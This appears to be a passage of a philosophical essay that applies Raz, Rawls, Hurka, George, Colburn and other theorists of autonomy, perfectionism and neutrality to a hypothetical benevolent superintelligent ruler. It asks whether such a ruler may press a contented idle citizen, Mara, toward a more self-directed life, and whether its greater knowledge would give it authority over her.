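Raz adds that autonomy "is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". Wall discusses Raz's example of a person who counts pebbles on a beach. Raz thinks this person must wrongly believe that the counting has some point, and he thinks that choosing it freely does not make it any better for them. On this view, a government that discourages pebble-counting deprives nobody of valuable autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that Raz's claim is too strong. Wall partly agrees, because people also exercise autonomy when they reject a worthless option, so having one to reject may do them some good.

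But Mara's idleness differs from counting pebbles, because resting, hearing music and eating well are all worth doing. They may be less her own if she leaves the arrangements to the ruler, but they still have value, so Raz's remark about the good gives the ruler little reason to stop them.

Raz concludes from these premises that everyone, and governments above all, has a duty not to coerce or manipulate people in a society like ours. They also have a duty to help people acquire the abilities that an autonomous life requires, including emotional and imaginative ones, and to make sure that worthwhile options exist. Governments may subsidise these options, tax people to pay for them, and discourage or even eliminate repugnant options, provided they do not use force against people who are doing no harm.

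Raz thinks nobody can make another person autonomous. One can bring a horse to water, he says, but "one cannot make it drink". Autonomous people determine the course of their own lives, so others can do little more than supply the conditions for autonomy. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit, because it follows from what autonomy is. A ruler can force Mara to plan her week, and she may even plan it well, but the ruler will have made the most important decision about her life for her. She may carry on willingly once she has started, as some children do after their parents have made them practise the piano, but then the autonomous part of her life begins when the force stops.

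The ruler might try something less direct than giving Mara orders. If people in a certain kind of society can prosper only by being autonomous, it could build that kind of society around her and let her decide how to respond. It would cut back its own services and arrange for good housing, interesting company and a place in the life of the town to go to people who made their own decisions.

Raz's argument does not support this plan. He describes what people who already live in an autonomy-supporting society need to do well there, which is no reason to create such a society around people who were managing without one. If a ruler took away the life Mara was content with and then pointed out that she must now be autonomous to prosper, the ruler would have made Raz's premise true to her detriment. Her situation would be a much milder version of the island example, with exclusion as the threat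 instead of the beast.

The ruler can reply that it cannot avoid shaping society. George Sher, whom Wall quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that every government influences people's preferences and incentives whether it means to or not, and that doing so on purpose need not reduce their autonomy any further. A ruler that could change almost anything has even less basis for claiming to be uninvolved. Other people's interests are also at stake, because nobody can live in a self-governing town alone. Those who want to live in one need the ruler to protect a culture in which enough people take part.

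Total service may also tempt people who, when calmer, would prefer to manage for themselves. Wall calls options like this enticing, and argues that adding one can leave a person with less control over their life, as the Sirens' song would have done for Ulysses. John Stanton-Ife, in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, doubts for a similar reason that worthless options are always harmless. Serious gambling, for example, can ruin the families and careers that gamblers care about most, so removing it might help them. The ruler could reasonably make people wait a month before it took over their affairs. That would protect anyone who was merely tempted, and Mara would still ask for the service afterwards.

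Raz's remarks on minorities whose culture does not value autonomy suggest where the ruler should stop. He thinks a government may draw such a community gradually into the surrounding society, but that tearing its members away may leave them unable to live any sort of normal life. He would let the community continue as long as it offers its members, including the young, acceptable prospects. Wall adds that autonomy has a conservative side, since a family farmer who has given his life to the farm cannot live on his own terms without it, however many other jobs are open to him. People who have spent forty years in the ruler's care will likewise have habits and friendships that suit that life. So the ruler may build a society of self-directed people alongside Mara and bring up children in it, but it should leave her a decent way to stay as she is.

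### Two reasons against force

Mill's harm principle allows force only to prevent harm to others. Raz widens it to include harm that people do to themselves, and he defines harm unusually, as a reduction in someone's prospects. Stanton-Ife points out in the current version of *The Limits of Law* that this definition handles some cases awkwardly, because hurting people harms them even if it closes off none of their options, and animals can be harmed without having any autonomy to lose.

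Raz's version therefore allows some force for Mara's own sake. He accepts that a person may have to give up some autonomy now to have more later. If her judgement were fading from lack of use, the ruler could argue that she was harming her future self and could require only as much practice as she needed to keep it.

Raz sees no objection in principle to a government acting on any sound moral reason. He still accepts a harm principle, because he thinks using force as a means violates autonomy in two ways. It destroys the person's independence, which expresses domination and disrespect. It is also indiscriminate, because a prison sentence meant to keep someone from one bad activity also takes away their work, family life, friendships and part in politics.

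The claim about indiscriminate damage is true of prison but much less true of other penalties. Stanton-Ife gives the example of Jermaine Pennant, an English footballer who played in top-division matches with an electronic tag under his sock while serving a sentence for drink-driving. Pennant clearly still had plenty of valuable options. Raz grants that some kinds of coercion are less severe, but thinks that all of them, "at least in this world", also limit choices that nobody meant to restrict.

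A superintelligence might be able to block a single worthless pastime and nothing else, without police, trials or mistakes of identity. Raz's objection that coercion does indiscriminate damage would then have little force against bans. It would still have some force against commands, because ordering Mara to be at the council at seven stops her from doing anything else at that time. But the council takes only two hours a week, and Raz asks only for an adequate range of options. Under a ruler this precise, his case against compelling her has to rest mainly on the claim that coercion is disrespectful.

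Raz argues that coercion and manipulation are disrespectful partly by convention. Because coercion usually reduces people's options and manipulation usually distorts their decisions, both have come to express contempt even when they do no damage. The convention has exceptions, since there is nothing wrong with forcibly stopping someone from stepping in front of a car. On this account, the objection that force is disrespectful depends partly on the objection that it does damage. If the ruler's force never deprived anyone of a good option, it would no longer have the effects that made force insulting. After a few generations, people might mind being ordered to attend the council no more than they now mind being pulled out of the way of a car.

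The ruler could speed up that change by teaching people not to resent force. But if it did so to be free to use force on them, it would be manipulating them, which Raz thinks violates their independence just as coercion does. Some of what he says about independence also doesn't depend on the convention. The older version of *The Limits of Law* illustrates this with a willing slave, who spends the day on worthwhile work and would do exactly the same if free. The slave loses no option they want, but Raz thinks they still lack autonomy because of their relation to the owner. Mara is in a similar relation to her ruler even before it gives her any orders. This doesn't justify giving her orders, since each one would exercise the ruler's power over her.

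Stanton-Ife mainly objects that Raz cannot use disrespect to decide which uses of force to forbid. If coercion is an insult, it insults the thief as much as the idler, yet Raz wants to allow it against the thief. Stanton-Ife also cites Gerald Dworkin's argument that force may express disrespect only for what a person does, not for the person. These objections are less persuasive in Mara's case. A ruler that stops a thief protects the owner, whose interests count as much as the thief's. If it forces Mara to go to the council, it protects nobody else and overrides her judgement on a matter that concerns only her. It also objects to her whole way of life, which is hard to separate from who she is. On Raz's theory of authority, a ruler that knows better than she does can sometimes have a right to issue orders, but it would still owe her an explanation of why this decision should not be hers.

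Wall doubts that an insult from the state does much damage to a person's autonomy. Most people's dealings with their government are impersonal, so Wall thinks they can treat a wrongful law much as they would treat a natural obstacle. Interference from a spouse or an employer is worse because it spoils a relationship that matters to them. But Mara's ruler is closely involved in her daily life. It chose her breakfast and knows how she spends every evening, so by Wall's reasoning its disrespect should damage her autonomy a good deal.

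Closeness might also make force more acceptable. In *Liberty and Trust* (1996), Raz allowed that people may coerce someone for their own good if the reason is good enough and the person reasonably trusts them. Mara trusts the ruler with everything, but she gave that trust to a ruler that did what she asked, and she might stop trusting it once it gave her an order. The point about disrespect seems strong enough to rule out conscripting her onto the council in the hope of making her life somewhat fuller, but it does not rule out force in every case. If an hour's practice a year were the only way to make sure that she could still leave the arrangement, forcing her to practise would be a small insult, and there would be a good reason for it.

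### Hurka's higher standard and George's objection

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) would give the ruler more latitude than Raz does. Hurka identifies the good with the development of human nature, which includes the body, the capacity for knowledge and the capacity for rational action. People develop their capacity for rational action by pursuing complex, long-term goals that unite many smaller aims. Hurka wants everyone to seek the greatest development of all human beings at all times, so a person has never done enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with extraordinary potential who achieves only a modest amount and falls short by this standard. Raz, by contrast, thinks that many different lives are good in ways that nobody can rank, and he does not ask anyone to live the most accomplished one.

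Hurka gives autonomy some value. As Wall quotes him, people who choose from several options determine what they do not do as well as what they do, and this makes them more widely active. But he treats autonomy as one good among others, which a larger gain elsewhere can outweigh. Suppose that ten years of compulsion would turn Mara into a fine architect. A ruler that followed Hurka would have to weigh her buildings against her lost choices, and might conclude that the buildings mattered more. Raz could object that the ruler had designed her life for her.

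The Hounded Woman also does surprisingly well by Hurka's standard, because she acts with great skill and a single aim organises everything she does. She falls short because her plans reach no further than the next escape and she has no time to learn about anything but the beast's habits. A ruler that wanted only to maximise development might conclude that the island should have longer intervals between attacks and more varied problems. Raz's simpler answer is that she should be able to leave the island.

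Hurka does not recommend such things. He thinks coercion is a clumsy way to promote human excellence, and many of the goods depend on people directing themselves. Under a human government, Hurka and Raz would therefore often support the same policies, such as subsidies for the arts and good schools. But a superintelligence might be much less clumsy. It could probably make Mara learn and achieve more, even if it could not make her autonomous. Its subjects would therefore have more reason than we do to care which of the two theories it held.

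Robert George, an American philosopher in the natural law tradition, objects to Raz's view that the law should discourage victimless immorality without making it a crime. In *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, and at greater length in *Making Men Moral* (1993), George argues that this restraint does not follow from Raz's premises. If autonomy has no value when people use it for bad ends, a law that stops them from doing so takes away nothing valuable. Such a law need not be contemptuous either, since legislators may ban a degrading practice out of concern for the people it degrades. Stanton-Ife reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that if coercion does serious damage, it needs a strong justification, but the justification need not be the prevention of harm.

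George seems right that Raz's claim about bad ends cannot support the harm principle. Raz has to rely on independence instead, and a person can lose their independence without suffering much harm in the ordinary sense. But this objection gives the ruler only limited help, because George is defending laws against vice, and Mara's life is not obviously vicious. Kant would have found fault with it, since he held that people have a duty to themselves to develop their talents and not spend their lives in idleness and pleasure. A ruler might combine that duty with George's argument and conclude that it may enforce her self-improvement. But George insists that laws cannot make people moral, because people become moral only by choosing the right thing for the right reason, and Mara would not be doing that if she went to the council to avoid a penalty. Kant also thought no one else could have a duty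 to perfect her, because a person's perfection lies in setting their own ends.

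## Rawls and the case for neutrality about how to live

Raz, Hurka and George disagree about force, but they would all let a government act on a view of what makes a life good, whereas John Rawls would not. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from an "original position", in which they do not know their class, their talents or their conception of the good. They do know that they may have religious, moral or cultural commitments that they could not bear to put at risk. They therefore want things useful for almost any purpose, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which Rawls calls primary goods. One of them might turn out to be Mara, and another might be the kind of person who sits on three councils.

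### Why the parties reject a principle of perfection

In its strict form, a principle of perfection requires a society to arrange its institutions to achieve as much excellence as possible in art, science and culture. The parties have no shared standard of excellence, and if they adopted one, any of them might lose their freedom for its sake. Equal rights would also be insecure, because resources spent on the most gifted people might keep producing more excellence, and a society that wanted the greatest total would then favour those few.

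On a more moderate view, a government weighs excellence against liberty and equality. This is closer to what Mara's ruler believes, and Rawls admits that such views are "not easy to argue against" when they give excellence only modest weight. He replies that the parties still have no basis for agreeing on the weight, and that standards of excellence are too imprecise for politics. He also suspects that people fall back on these standards when better arguments fail. For example, people who want to ban certain sexual relationships as degrading, for the sake of those involved, have often been unable to show that the relationships wrong anybody. He thinks a government may restrict what people do only if it shows that their actions interfere with others' basic liberties or violate some obligation or duty, and Mara's do neither.

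A superintelligence might judge excellence by a precise standard, without any discomfort about sex. That would answer Rawls's objection that such standards are imprecise, but it would give the parties in the original position more reason to fear for their freedom. A ruler that measured excellence more accurately could more reliably identify the people whose freedom stands in the way of it.

Rawls thinks it is often beyond question that one person's work is better than another's. But he denies that people whose activities are finer may use the state to win more liberty or a larger share of resources. He thinks they should pursue excellence as they pursue religion, by joining with others who care about it and paying their own way. In his view, opera's intrinsic value does not justify a government subsidy if other people must bear a significant cost and get nothing in return. He would let citizens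 tax themselves for the arts for any reason, provided that everyone who pays agrees.

The ruler can build Mara's workshop without taxing anyone, so the complaint about taxing people to fund opera does not apply. The ruler may supply workshops to people who want them, just as it supplies dinners. Offering her a larger flat for joining the council is harder to defend. If the ruler's reason is that councillors lead better lives, it is giving out housing according to the worth of people's activities, which Rawls rules out.

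### The Aristotelian Principle

Rawls did have a view about what people enjoy. His Aristotelian Principle is that, other things equal, people enjoy using the abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. He named the principle after Aristotle, who never quite stated it, and thought Mill came very close to it in *Utilitarianism*.

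Rawls pictures activities as chains, in which each step uses all the skills of the one before and some new ones. People tend to move up a chain until further enjoyment no longer outweighs the strain of learning, or until they would rather spend the time on another chain. That is why most people tie their shoelaces plainly, though a prisoner with little else to do might develop an elaborate way of tying them. Watching skilled people also makes others want to do what they do.

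If Rawls is right about this, the ruler should seldom need to push people. It can make learning less of a strain by providing a patient teacher, and it can let Mara see her neighbours enjoying their work. It should also be wary of doing too much for people, because they often start on a chain out of need, and few would learn to cook if dinner always arrived. Rawls thinks that institutions must leave a large place for the tendency he describes, since otherwise people will find their way of life "dull and empty". The ruler therefore has a reason to keep openings plentiful that is based on what people would enjoy and doesn't require ranking their lives.

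The evidence for the principle is thin. Rawls points to everyday experience, the play of children and animals, and a guess about natural selection. He also calls it a tendency that other motives can override, such as fear of the risks of training. The principle doesn't favour any particular activity either. After ten years of concerts, Mara may have a very discriminating ear, and a ruler that looked only for skill in planning and carpentry would miss it.

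Suppose that Mara still declines everything. Rawls considers an intelligent man who earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic fear of company. But if the man's nature is to enjoy nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change this, then counting grass is what is good for him. Raz, by contrast, thought that counting pebbles did nothing for the person who chose it. For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful and well-informed thought. Part of choosing that plan is deciding how much effort to put into making decisions, and Mara may already have done so.

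A superintelligence probably could change the grass-counter, but Rawls's remarks on paternalism imply that it may not. He imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards, but Rawls says that nobody may impose the process on them. Others may override our wishes for our own good only when our reason or will has evidently failed, and even then they must follow our settled aims as far as they know them. This forbids the ruler's most drastic method, altering Mara's desires, even if she would be grateful. The ruler can wait if the Aristotelian Principle is true of her, but Rawls does not allow it to pressure her even if the principle is not.

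### Reasonable disagreement

Rawls later decided that his first book had relied on an impossible society, one in which everybody accepts the same liberal philosophy. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls 2005, first published in 1993) starts from the fact that free people go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life. Rawls attributes much of this disagreement to the "burdens of judgement", which lead even careful and honest people to weigh evidence and values differently. Reasonable people, in his sense, accept this about one another, offer fair terms of cooperation, and think it wrong to use political power to suppress other reasonable views. Being reasonable depends on how people treat their fellow citizens and has little to do with how wisely they plan their lives. Mara easily counts as reasonable, because she isn't trying to impose anything on anyone.

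On fundamental political questions, Rawls wants officials and citizens to give one another reasons that all of them could accept as free and equal citizens. He calls this public reason. It excludes arguments that rest only on scripture or only on a secular ideal of life. For example, legislators deciding whether to criminalise homosexual relations should ask mainly whether the law would infringe people's civil rights, not whether such relations fit "a worthy idea of full human good", even a sound and non-religious one. The ruler's case for an active life therefore does not count as a public reason just because it is secular and well argued.

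Rawls treats autonomy in the same way. He separates political autonomy, which is legal independence and an equal share in political power, from the moral autonomy of people who critically examine their deepest ends, as Mill hoped they would. Many citizens, including some religious believers, reasonably reject moral autonomy as an ideal, so he thinks a government may not base its laws on it. A ruler that follows Rawls therefore can't justify its laws by appealing to the kind of autonomy that Raz treats as the chief political good.

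The ruler's own position is also hard to justify. Mara and her most energetic neighbour both lack political autonomy, because the ruler has final authority over them. Rawls mentions autocrats who object that democracy denies values that only their rule can secure. He calls this view politically unreasonable and thinks nothing more need be said. A superintelligence that kept power to make people flourish would be an autocrat of this kind. It can still limit itself to the reasons that a legitimate government could give, and "a neutral ruler" here means one that does so.

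Neutrality of this kind concerns a government's aims. Rawls accepts that some ways of life will lose followers even under fair institutions, and he expects their adherents to put up with it. Other philosophers define neutrality differently, and their definitions give different results in Mara's town. Suppose nine in ten residents believe an active life is best. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Wall describes a version of neutrality that lets a state promote whatever its society agrees is good. That version would let the ruler promote activity, but Wall points out that it would also let a state promote a popular religion. If neutrality instead requires the consent of everyone subject to the ruler, Mara can refuse. She has similar protection if neutrality bars the ruler from justifying its policies by views that people reasonably dispute.

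But a policy with a neutral justification can still be intended to favour one way of life. The ruler might fill the council on the grounds that meetings reduce loneliness or prevent feuds, when it actually wants people like Mara to live differently. Some neutralists therefore also forbid a state to aim at favouring one way of life, even as a means to a neutral end. This extra rule matters more for a superintelligent ruler than for a parliament, because the ruler could find a respectable public reason for almost anything.

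### What citizens need to be able to do

Rawls does let a government cultivate some faculties. He says citizens have two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know they have a fundamental interest in exercising these powers. A government may encourage the virtues fair cooperation requires, such as tolerance and a willingness to compromise, and may educate children for citizenship. In *Liberal Democracy*, Gingell and Winch quote Rawls as asking "far less" of schools than a liberalism that promotes autonomy and individuality would. He wants children to learn their constitutional rights, and to grow up able to cooperate with others and support themselves.

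Under a superintelligence, adults would need few of these abilities, because nobody would have to be self-supporting. Rawls remarked that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no claim on public funds, because he thought of society as a scheme in which everyone does a fair share of the work. Surfers who live on public money live on other people's labour, but Mara doesn't, because the ruler does the work.

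Rawls rejects the view that taking part in politics is the chief human good, since that is one more contested ideal. But he accepts the republican argument that citizens must take part widely because power will otherwise fall to ambitious people who abuse it. This argument does not apply in Mara's town while the ruler keeps final authority. If the ruler stays benevolent, nobody's liberties depend on her vigilance, and if it turns bad, no neighbourhood council could stop it.

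The argument would regain its force if the ruler meant to give up power. Rawls thinks that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, and to help set them up where they do not exist, at least when this is not much of a burden. A people about to govern itself would need jurors, councillors and voters who could tell a good argument from a bad one. The ruler could then ask Mara to learn her part for her neighbours' sake, and a few evenings a year would be a small burden. Rawls's best reason for making her use her judgement therefore applies only if the ruler plans to step down, because otherwise she would be training to make decisions that the ruler intends to keep for itself.

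Mara still needs a sense of justice, because she could bully or slander her neighbours, but respecting their rights takes little planning or skill. Her capacity to revise her way of life matters more. The parties in the original position would want to insure themselves against losing this capacity, and Rawls expects them to consent to some penalties that protect them from their own foolishness. They might well agree that anyone who hands over all their affairs must review the arrangement once a year. That is close to what Raz's theory allowed, though Rawls bases it on what people would accept before they knew their own ideals. He would not let the ruler go much further while Mara's judgement is sound.

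### Respect for reason and respect for doctrines

Later defenders of neutrality have looked for simpler foundations than the original position, which not everyone accepts. Charles Larmore starts from respect for persons, whom he describes as beings that can think and act on the basis of reasons. He argues that if we use political force on people, we must be able to justify our principles to them as fully as to ourselves. When we disagree about the good, we have to set our views of it aside and argue from common ground. On this view, the ruler would need a reason for pushing Mara that she could accept given what she already believes, and it has none.

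Wall replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that respecting people's reason is different from respecting the doctrines they hold. Because people can change their minds, a government that favours a sound ideal and openly explains why is engaging their reason, and arguably respects it more than one that treats their present opinions as fixed. Martha Nussbaum answers that people's doctrines are so much a part of their search for meaning that official disparagement marks them as lesser citizens. Wall points out that this covers only beliefs central to who someone is. He also asks how reasonable a belief has to be to earn the state's respect. Many familiar creeds will fail if a belief must survive new evidence and critical reflection. But if any sincere attempt to find meaning is enough, astrology would qualify, and the connection to respect for reason becomes unclear.

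Mara's outlook does well by the demanding standard, because she has listened to the case against it and kept it. Most of her busy neighbours have not tested their own outlooks this way. The appeal to identity supports her less, since she may simply like being idle and have no creed about it. Nussbaum's argument would then protect a mystic who left everything to Providence better than it protects her. That seems wrong, because a person's right to rest should not depend on having a philosophy about it.

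Wall's distinction is sound, but it offers little protection against a superintelligence. Respect for reason requires the ruler to give Mara valid reasons without impairing her ability to assess them, but it doesn't require the ruler to convince her. A judge may explain a sentence perfectly and still send the defendant to prison. Since the ruler can always explain itself, something else must limit what it does when Mara remains unpersuaded.

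### Independence and insult

Ronald Dworkin bases that limit on a right to ethical independence. He accepts that other people's examples and opinions inevitably influence how we live, but he insists that these influences should grow out of the free decisions of millions of people rather than be imposed by political majorities. Mara's ruler is a single agent rather than a majority, but its decisions affect nearly everything its subjects see and want. It can come closest to Dworkin's ideal by letting their requests determine what it provides.

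Wall thinks people have a more modest right, which covers the important decisions that shape their lives but does not forbid every official effort to promote the good. He adds, in line with Sher's point that every government shapes preferences, that an environment the state leaves alone may be full of pressures that impair people's judgement. Whether to run her own affairs is about as important a decision as a person can make, so Wall's modest right still protects Mara's refusal, though it does not entitle her to a town without a subsidised workshop.

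Jonathan Quong objects to subsidies as well. In his view, a state that steers people towards better pursuits presumes that some of them cannot form, pursue and revise a conception of the good for themselves. He thinks this denies their equal moral status and is insulting even if nobody loses any freedom. Wall answers that everyone's judgement is fallible. A state that enforces a disputed but correct view of justice also presumes that the dissenters are mistaken, and we do not usually think this demeans them. Some perfectionist policies also do not presume that people choose badly, since a government might fund science simply because discoveries are worth having.

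Much of the force of Quong's objection comes from the thought that some citizens are claiming to be better choosers than others. A superintelligence considers itself a better chooser than everybody, perhaps rightly, and it can believe this without ranking one subject below another. But it does rank them if it presses Mara to change and leaves the councillors alone. The insult would be worse if the ruler made its opinion public. Rawls considers self-respect one of the most important primary goods, and he takes it to include a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out. Wall suggests that people should want their self-respect to be earned. Even so, someone who can dismiss an aunt's disapproval may find it hard to dismiss the published verdict of the most intelligent being in the world.

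### Good for most people

Gerald Gaus defends a stricter neutrality, in which a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Gaus thinks anti-smoking policies fail this test, because people who all value health may still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, defends a cautious perfectionism against him. Mang argues that a state may rely on judgements that nobody can reasonably doubt, such as that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people". On this view, the state should promote these goods without directly forcing anyone, and support many different valuable ways of living.

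Practical judgement is probably good for most people too, so Mang could let the ruler support workshops and councils for the town as a whole. He accepts that such claims have exceptions. A human government can rarely identify the exceptions or adapt its policies to them, so it has to treat them like everyone else. A ruler that knows each of its subjects cannot justify this in the same way. If Mara would gain little from planning her week, the fact that most people would gain a lot is no reason to press her.

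Wall has also proposed a form of neutrality that perfectionists could accept, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The state should support two ideals evenly if both have followers in the society and reason cannot rank one above the other. The ruler could not then favour sculptors over councillors if the two lives are equally good. The principle would also protect an idler whose days were full of friendship and music, if that life is as good as a busy one. But if Mara has few friends and mostly amuses herself, a perfectionist can rank her life lower. The ruler could then favour other lives over hers, though it would need a separate argument to force her into one.

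### Promoting autonomy without perfectionism

Some liberals want the state to promote autonomy but no other value. Colburn (2010), in *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy*, argues that this is consistent, even though autonomy is itself a value, because a state can promote autonomy as a second-order value without promoting any first-order value. Someone who thinks that life is about playing Bach's cello suites flawlessly, or about satisfying desires, has a first-order value. A second-order value refers to someone's judgement of what is valuable. "Follow your parents' values" is an example, since people cannot act on it until they know what their parents value. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what a valuable life is and living accordingly, so it is second-order because it refers to each person's own judgement.

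The distinction removes the contradiction but does not make autonomy neutral in Rawls's sense. A woman who believes she should obey her elders rather than decide such things for herself rejects the blank as well as the usual ways of filling it. Colburn could say that she has filled it with obedience. But then Mara has likewise filled hers with leisure, so the state has no complaint against her.

Quong argues that liberals cannot base their view on autonomy, hold a general rule against coercing people for their own good, and still let the state encourage good choices. A conception of autonomy strict enough to rule out all such coercion will probably rule out subsidies and incentives too, while one loose enough to allow incentives will also allow coercion aimed precisely at bad options. Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, replies that autonomy includes responsibility.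 To be autonomous, a person must be answerable for how her life goes, and it must go as she thinks it should because of what she freely does. He argues that successful coercion always reduces her responsibility, so a state committed to autonomy may not coerce her merely for her own sake.

Colburn mentions in passing that a life may match a person's values because of "benevolent external management", and he does not count such a life as autonomous. Mara's life is similar, except that she chose the management herself. But she did not choose the details, and she is responsible for very little because the ruler bears every bad consequence. Colburn would therefore have some reason to want her to choose her own dinner and bear the consequences herself.

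Colburn's argument against force is weak where he takes it as uncontroversial that anyone committed to autonomy must refuse to undermine a person's autonomy except for the sake of others. Raz accepted that people may have to give up some autonomy now to have more later, and on those grounds a ruler could force Mara to plan for a month. To block this, Colburn has to treat autonomy as a limit on what others may do to her, not only as a good for the state to increase, which brings him closer to Rawls than to Raz.

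### Whether complete service is neutral

Rawls does not tell governments to satisfy people's wants, so neutrality does not by itself require the ruler to do what Mara asks. His principles govern how a society distributes liberties and other primary goods, without regard to how satisfied anyone is. If the ruler serves Mara because it thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants, it is acting on a contested view, just as it would be if it forced her into the workshop. A better reason to serve her would be that everyone has an equal claim on its help, and she has chosen to use hers to have someone run her affairs. Her neighbour uses the same share for timber and lessons, and a third person chooses land and solitude.

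Even if the superintelligence provides its services on fair terms, they will make idleness easier and a self-governing town harder to sustain. A human government can often say it did not foresee such effects, but the superintelligence does foresee them. Foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it, but that difference is less of an excuse than usual here. The ruler could provide its services automatically, only on request, or after a month's wait. It could defend each policy without appealing to any view of the good life, and it knows what sort of culture each would produce. Since it cannot choose among them on neutral grounds, its own taste for activity or comfort might decide the matter without anyone noticing. It would do better to let the residents vote, with Mara free to abstain, or to run different towns on different terms and let people move between them.

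A neutral ruler may therefore keep the workshop and the council open to Mara, as it would anything else that people ask for. It may make sure that she knows her rights and how to take her affairs back. It may not cut her services to make her do more, or reward her for joining the council on the grounds that councillors live better, even if the rewards did not manipulate her. It is less clear whether the ruler may try to persuade her. Rawls does not apply public reason to ordinary discussions in churches, clubs and universities, where people may argue for any way of life they like. But the ruler acts as an official in everything it does for Mara, including choosing her breakfast. It can answer honestly if she asks what it thinks of her life, but otherwise it should leave the subject to her friends.

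## Whether knowing better would give a superintelligence the right to decide

A neutral ruler keeps its opinion of Mara's life to itself. Many people who have no view about Rawls want this restraint from a government because they don't trust officials to know how anyone should live.

### Objections that a wise ruler would escape

Most everyday objections to perfectionist government concern competence or honesty. Officials are unsure which lives are good, and they know little about the people they want to improve. Majorities mistake their own habits for virtue. Lobbies capture programmes meant for everyone's benefit, and a power created by a decent government remains when a worse one takes office. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly, and in the wrong place. He also wanted people to try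 many ways of living, partly because nobody yet knew which were best.

A superintelligence that really was wise and good would avoid nearly all of these objections. It would know Mara better than her friends do, nobody could bribe it, and it would not hand its powers to a worse successor. It might even predict how most experiments in living would turn out. People who oppose perfectionism only because governments are stupid or corrupt would have little reason to oppose such a ruler. But its competence might also make it more restrained, since it would see how much people resent being improved.

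Some objections apply even if the ruler makes no mistakes. One is Raz's claim that nobody can make another person autonomous. Another is that someone can be right about what another person should do without having any standing to order it. A third is that a person who lives at the mercy of a master may be unfree however kind the master is.

### Knowing and being convinced

The ruler is convinced that people live better when they use their abilities, but it may not know this. To know it, the ruler would have to be right, and not by luck. A ruler that was sincerely wrong would build the same workshops and make the same speeches as one that was right. If it learned its values from human writing, it learned them mostly from people who enjoyed thinking enough to write books, and they may have overrated thinking. Greater intelligence would help it find flaws in its arguments, but it could still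 reason perfectly from a mistaken sense of how much using one's abilities matters.

The ruler's subjects could check some of what it tells them. If it predicts that after six weeks Mara will look forward to the workshop, a trial will show whether she does. A long record of correct predictions about what people enjoy and regret would be a good reason to believe the next one. The subjects could also test how far to trust its arguments. The ruler could argue for an active life to one group and for a restful life to another, without telling either group which it believed was better. If both groups came away equally convinced, being persuaded by the ruler would be poor evidence that it was right.

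None of these tests could show that an active life is better for Mara even if she enjoys it less. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) explains why such claims are hard to check. People who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and patients can see which doctor cures more people. But they can assess somebody's record of moral judgements only against their own considered moral opinions. Mara's busy neighbours may say that the ruler has excellent judgement about how to live, but they are comparing its answers with their own.

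### Raz's service conception of authority

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz restates his service conception, the theory that one person can have authority over another because of the service the authority provides. On this theory, an authority's order gives people a reason to do as it says and a reason not to act on certain considerations against doing so. The order replaces some of their own weighing of pros and cons rather than being added to it.

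Viehoff gives an example that shows why anyone would accept this. A passenger on a flight has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger already has a duty to help, and will help better by following the doctor's instructions than by working out each step alone.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions that an authority must meet on Raz's view. First, trying to follow the authority's directives must help people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them. Second, the authority must base its directives on those reasons, so it may not give orders merely for its own purposes. Third, acting on the right reasons in the matter at hand must be more important than deciding for oneself, a requirement Raz calls the independence condition.

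A superintelligence might meet the first condition almost everywhere. Raz thinks human governments have authority over some people and subjects but not others. In *The Morality of Freedom* he says that an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Under a superintelligence there would be no such experts. Mara would look after her health better and treat her neighbours more fairly if she did as it told her. She need not have consented either, because Raz thinks consent can do little more than complete the case for an authority that already nearly meets the conditions.

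Mara also does not have to agree about what her reasons are. Raz holds that people's reasons for action generally do not depend on their beliefs. If developing her judgement would be good for her, she has a reason to develop it whether or not she sees it. The ruler could then argue that ordering her to join the council serves her just as the doctor's instructions serve the passenger.

It is less clear whether she must be able to find out that the ruler has authority. In the 2006 article, Raz writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable", because people can reliably follow an authority only if they can reliably tell who has authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applies theories of legitimacy to a superintelligent governor, takes Raz's account to cover only cases where subjects can independently evaluate the authority's performance. This reading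 seems too strict, since Raz allows people to rely partly on others' testimony. Kirby also shows that Raz elsewhere upholds the authority of a perfectionist government over citizens whose false beliefs may prevent them from ever accepting it.

Raz claims that people who obey an authority still rely on themselves, because their own judgement tells them to recognise it. Kirby argues that Raz cannot keep this claim if authority need not in fact be knowable to the people it binds. Suppose Robert Nozick's libertarian theory were true, and Rawls had studied it seriously and still could not believe it. Raz might say that Rawls was capable in principle of seeing that it was true, but Kirby can find no sense of "capable" that would make this matter morally. Mara is in a similar position. If authority must in fact be knowable to her, the ruler has authority over her medicine but probably not over how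 active a life she leads. If it need not be, the ruler can bind her on both, but Raz must give up his claim about self-reliance.

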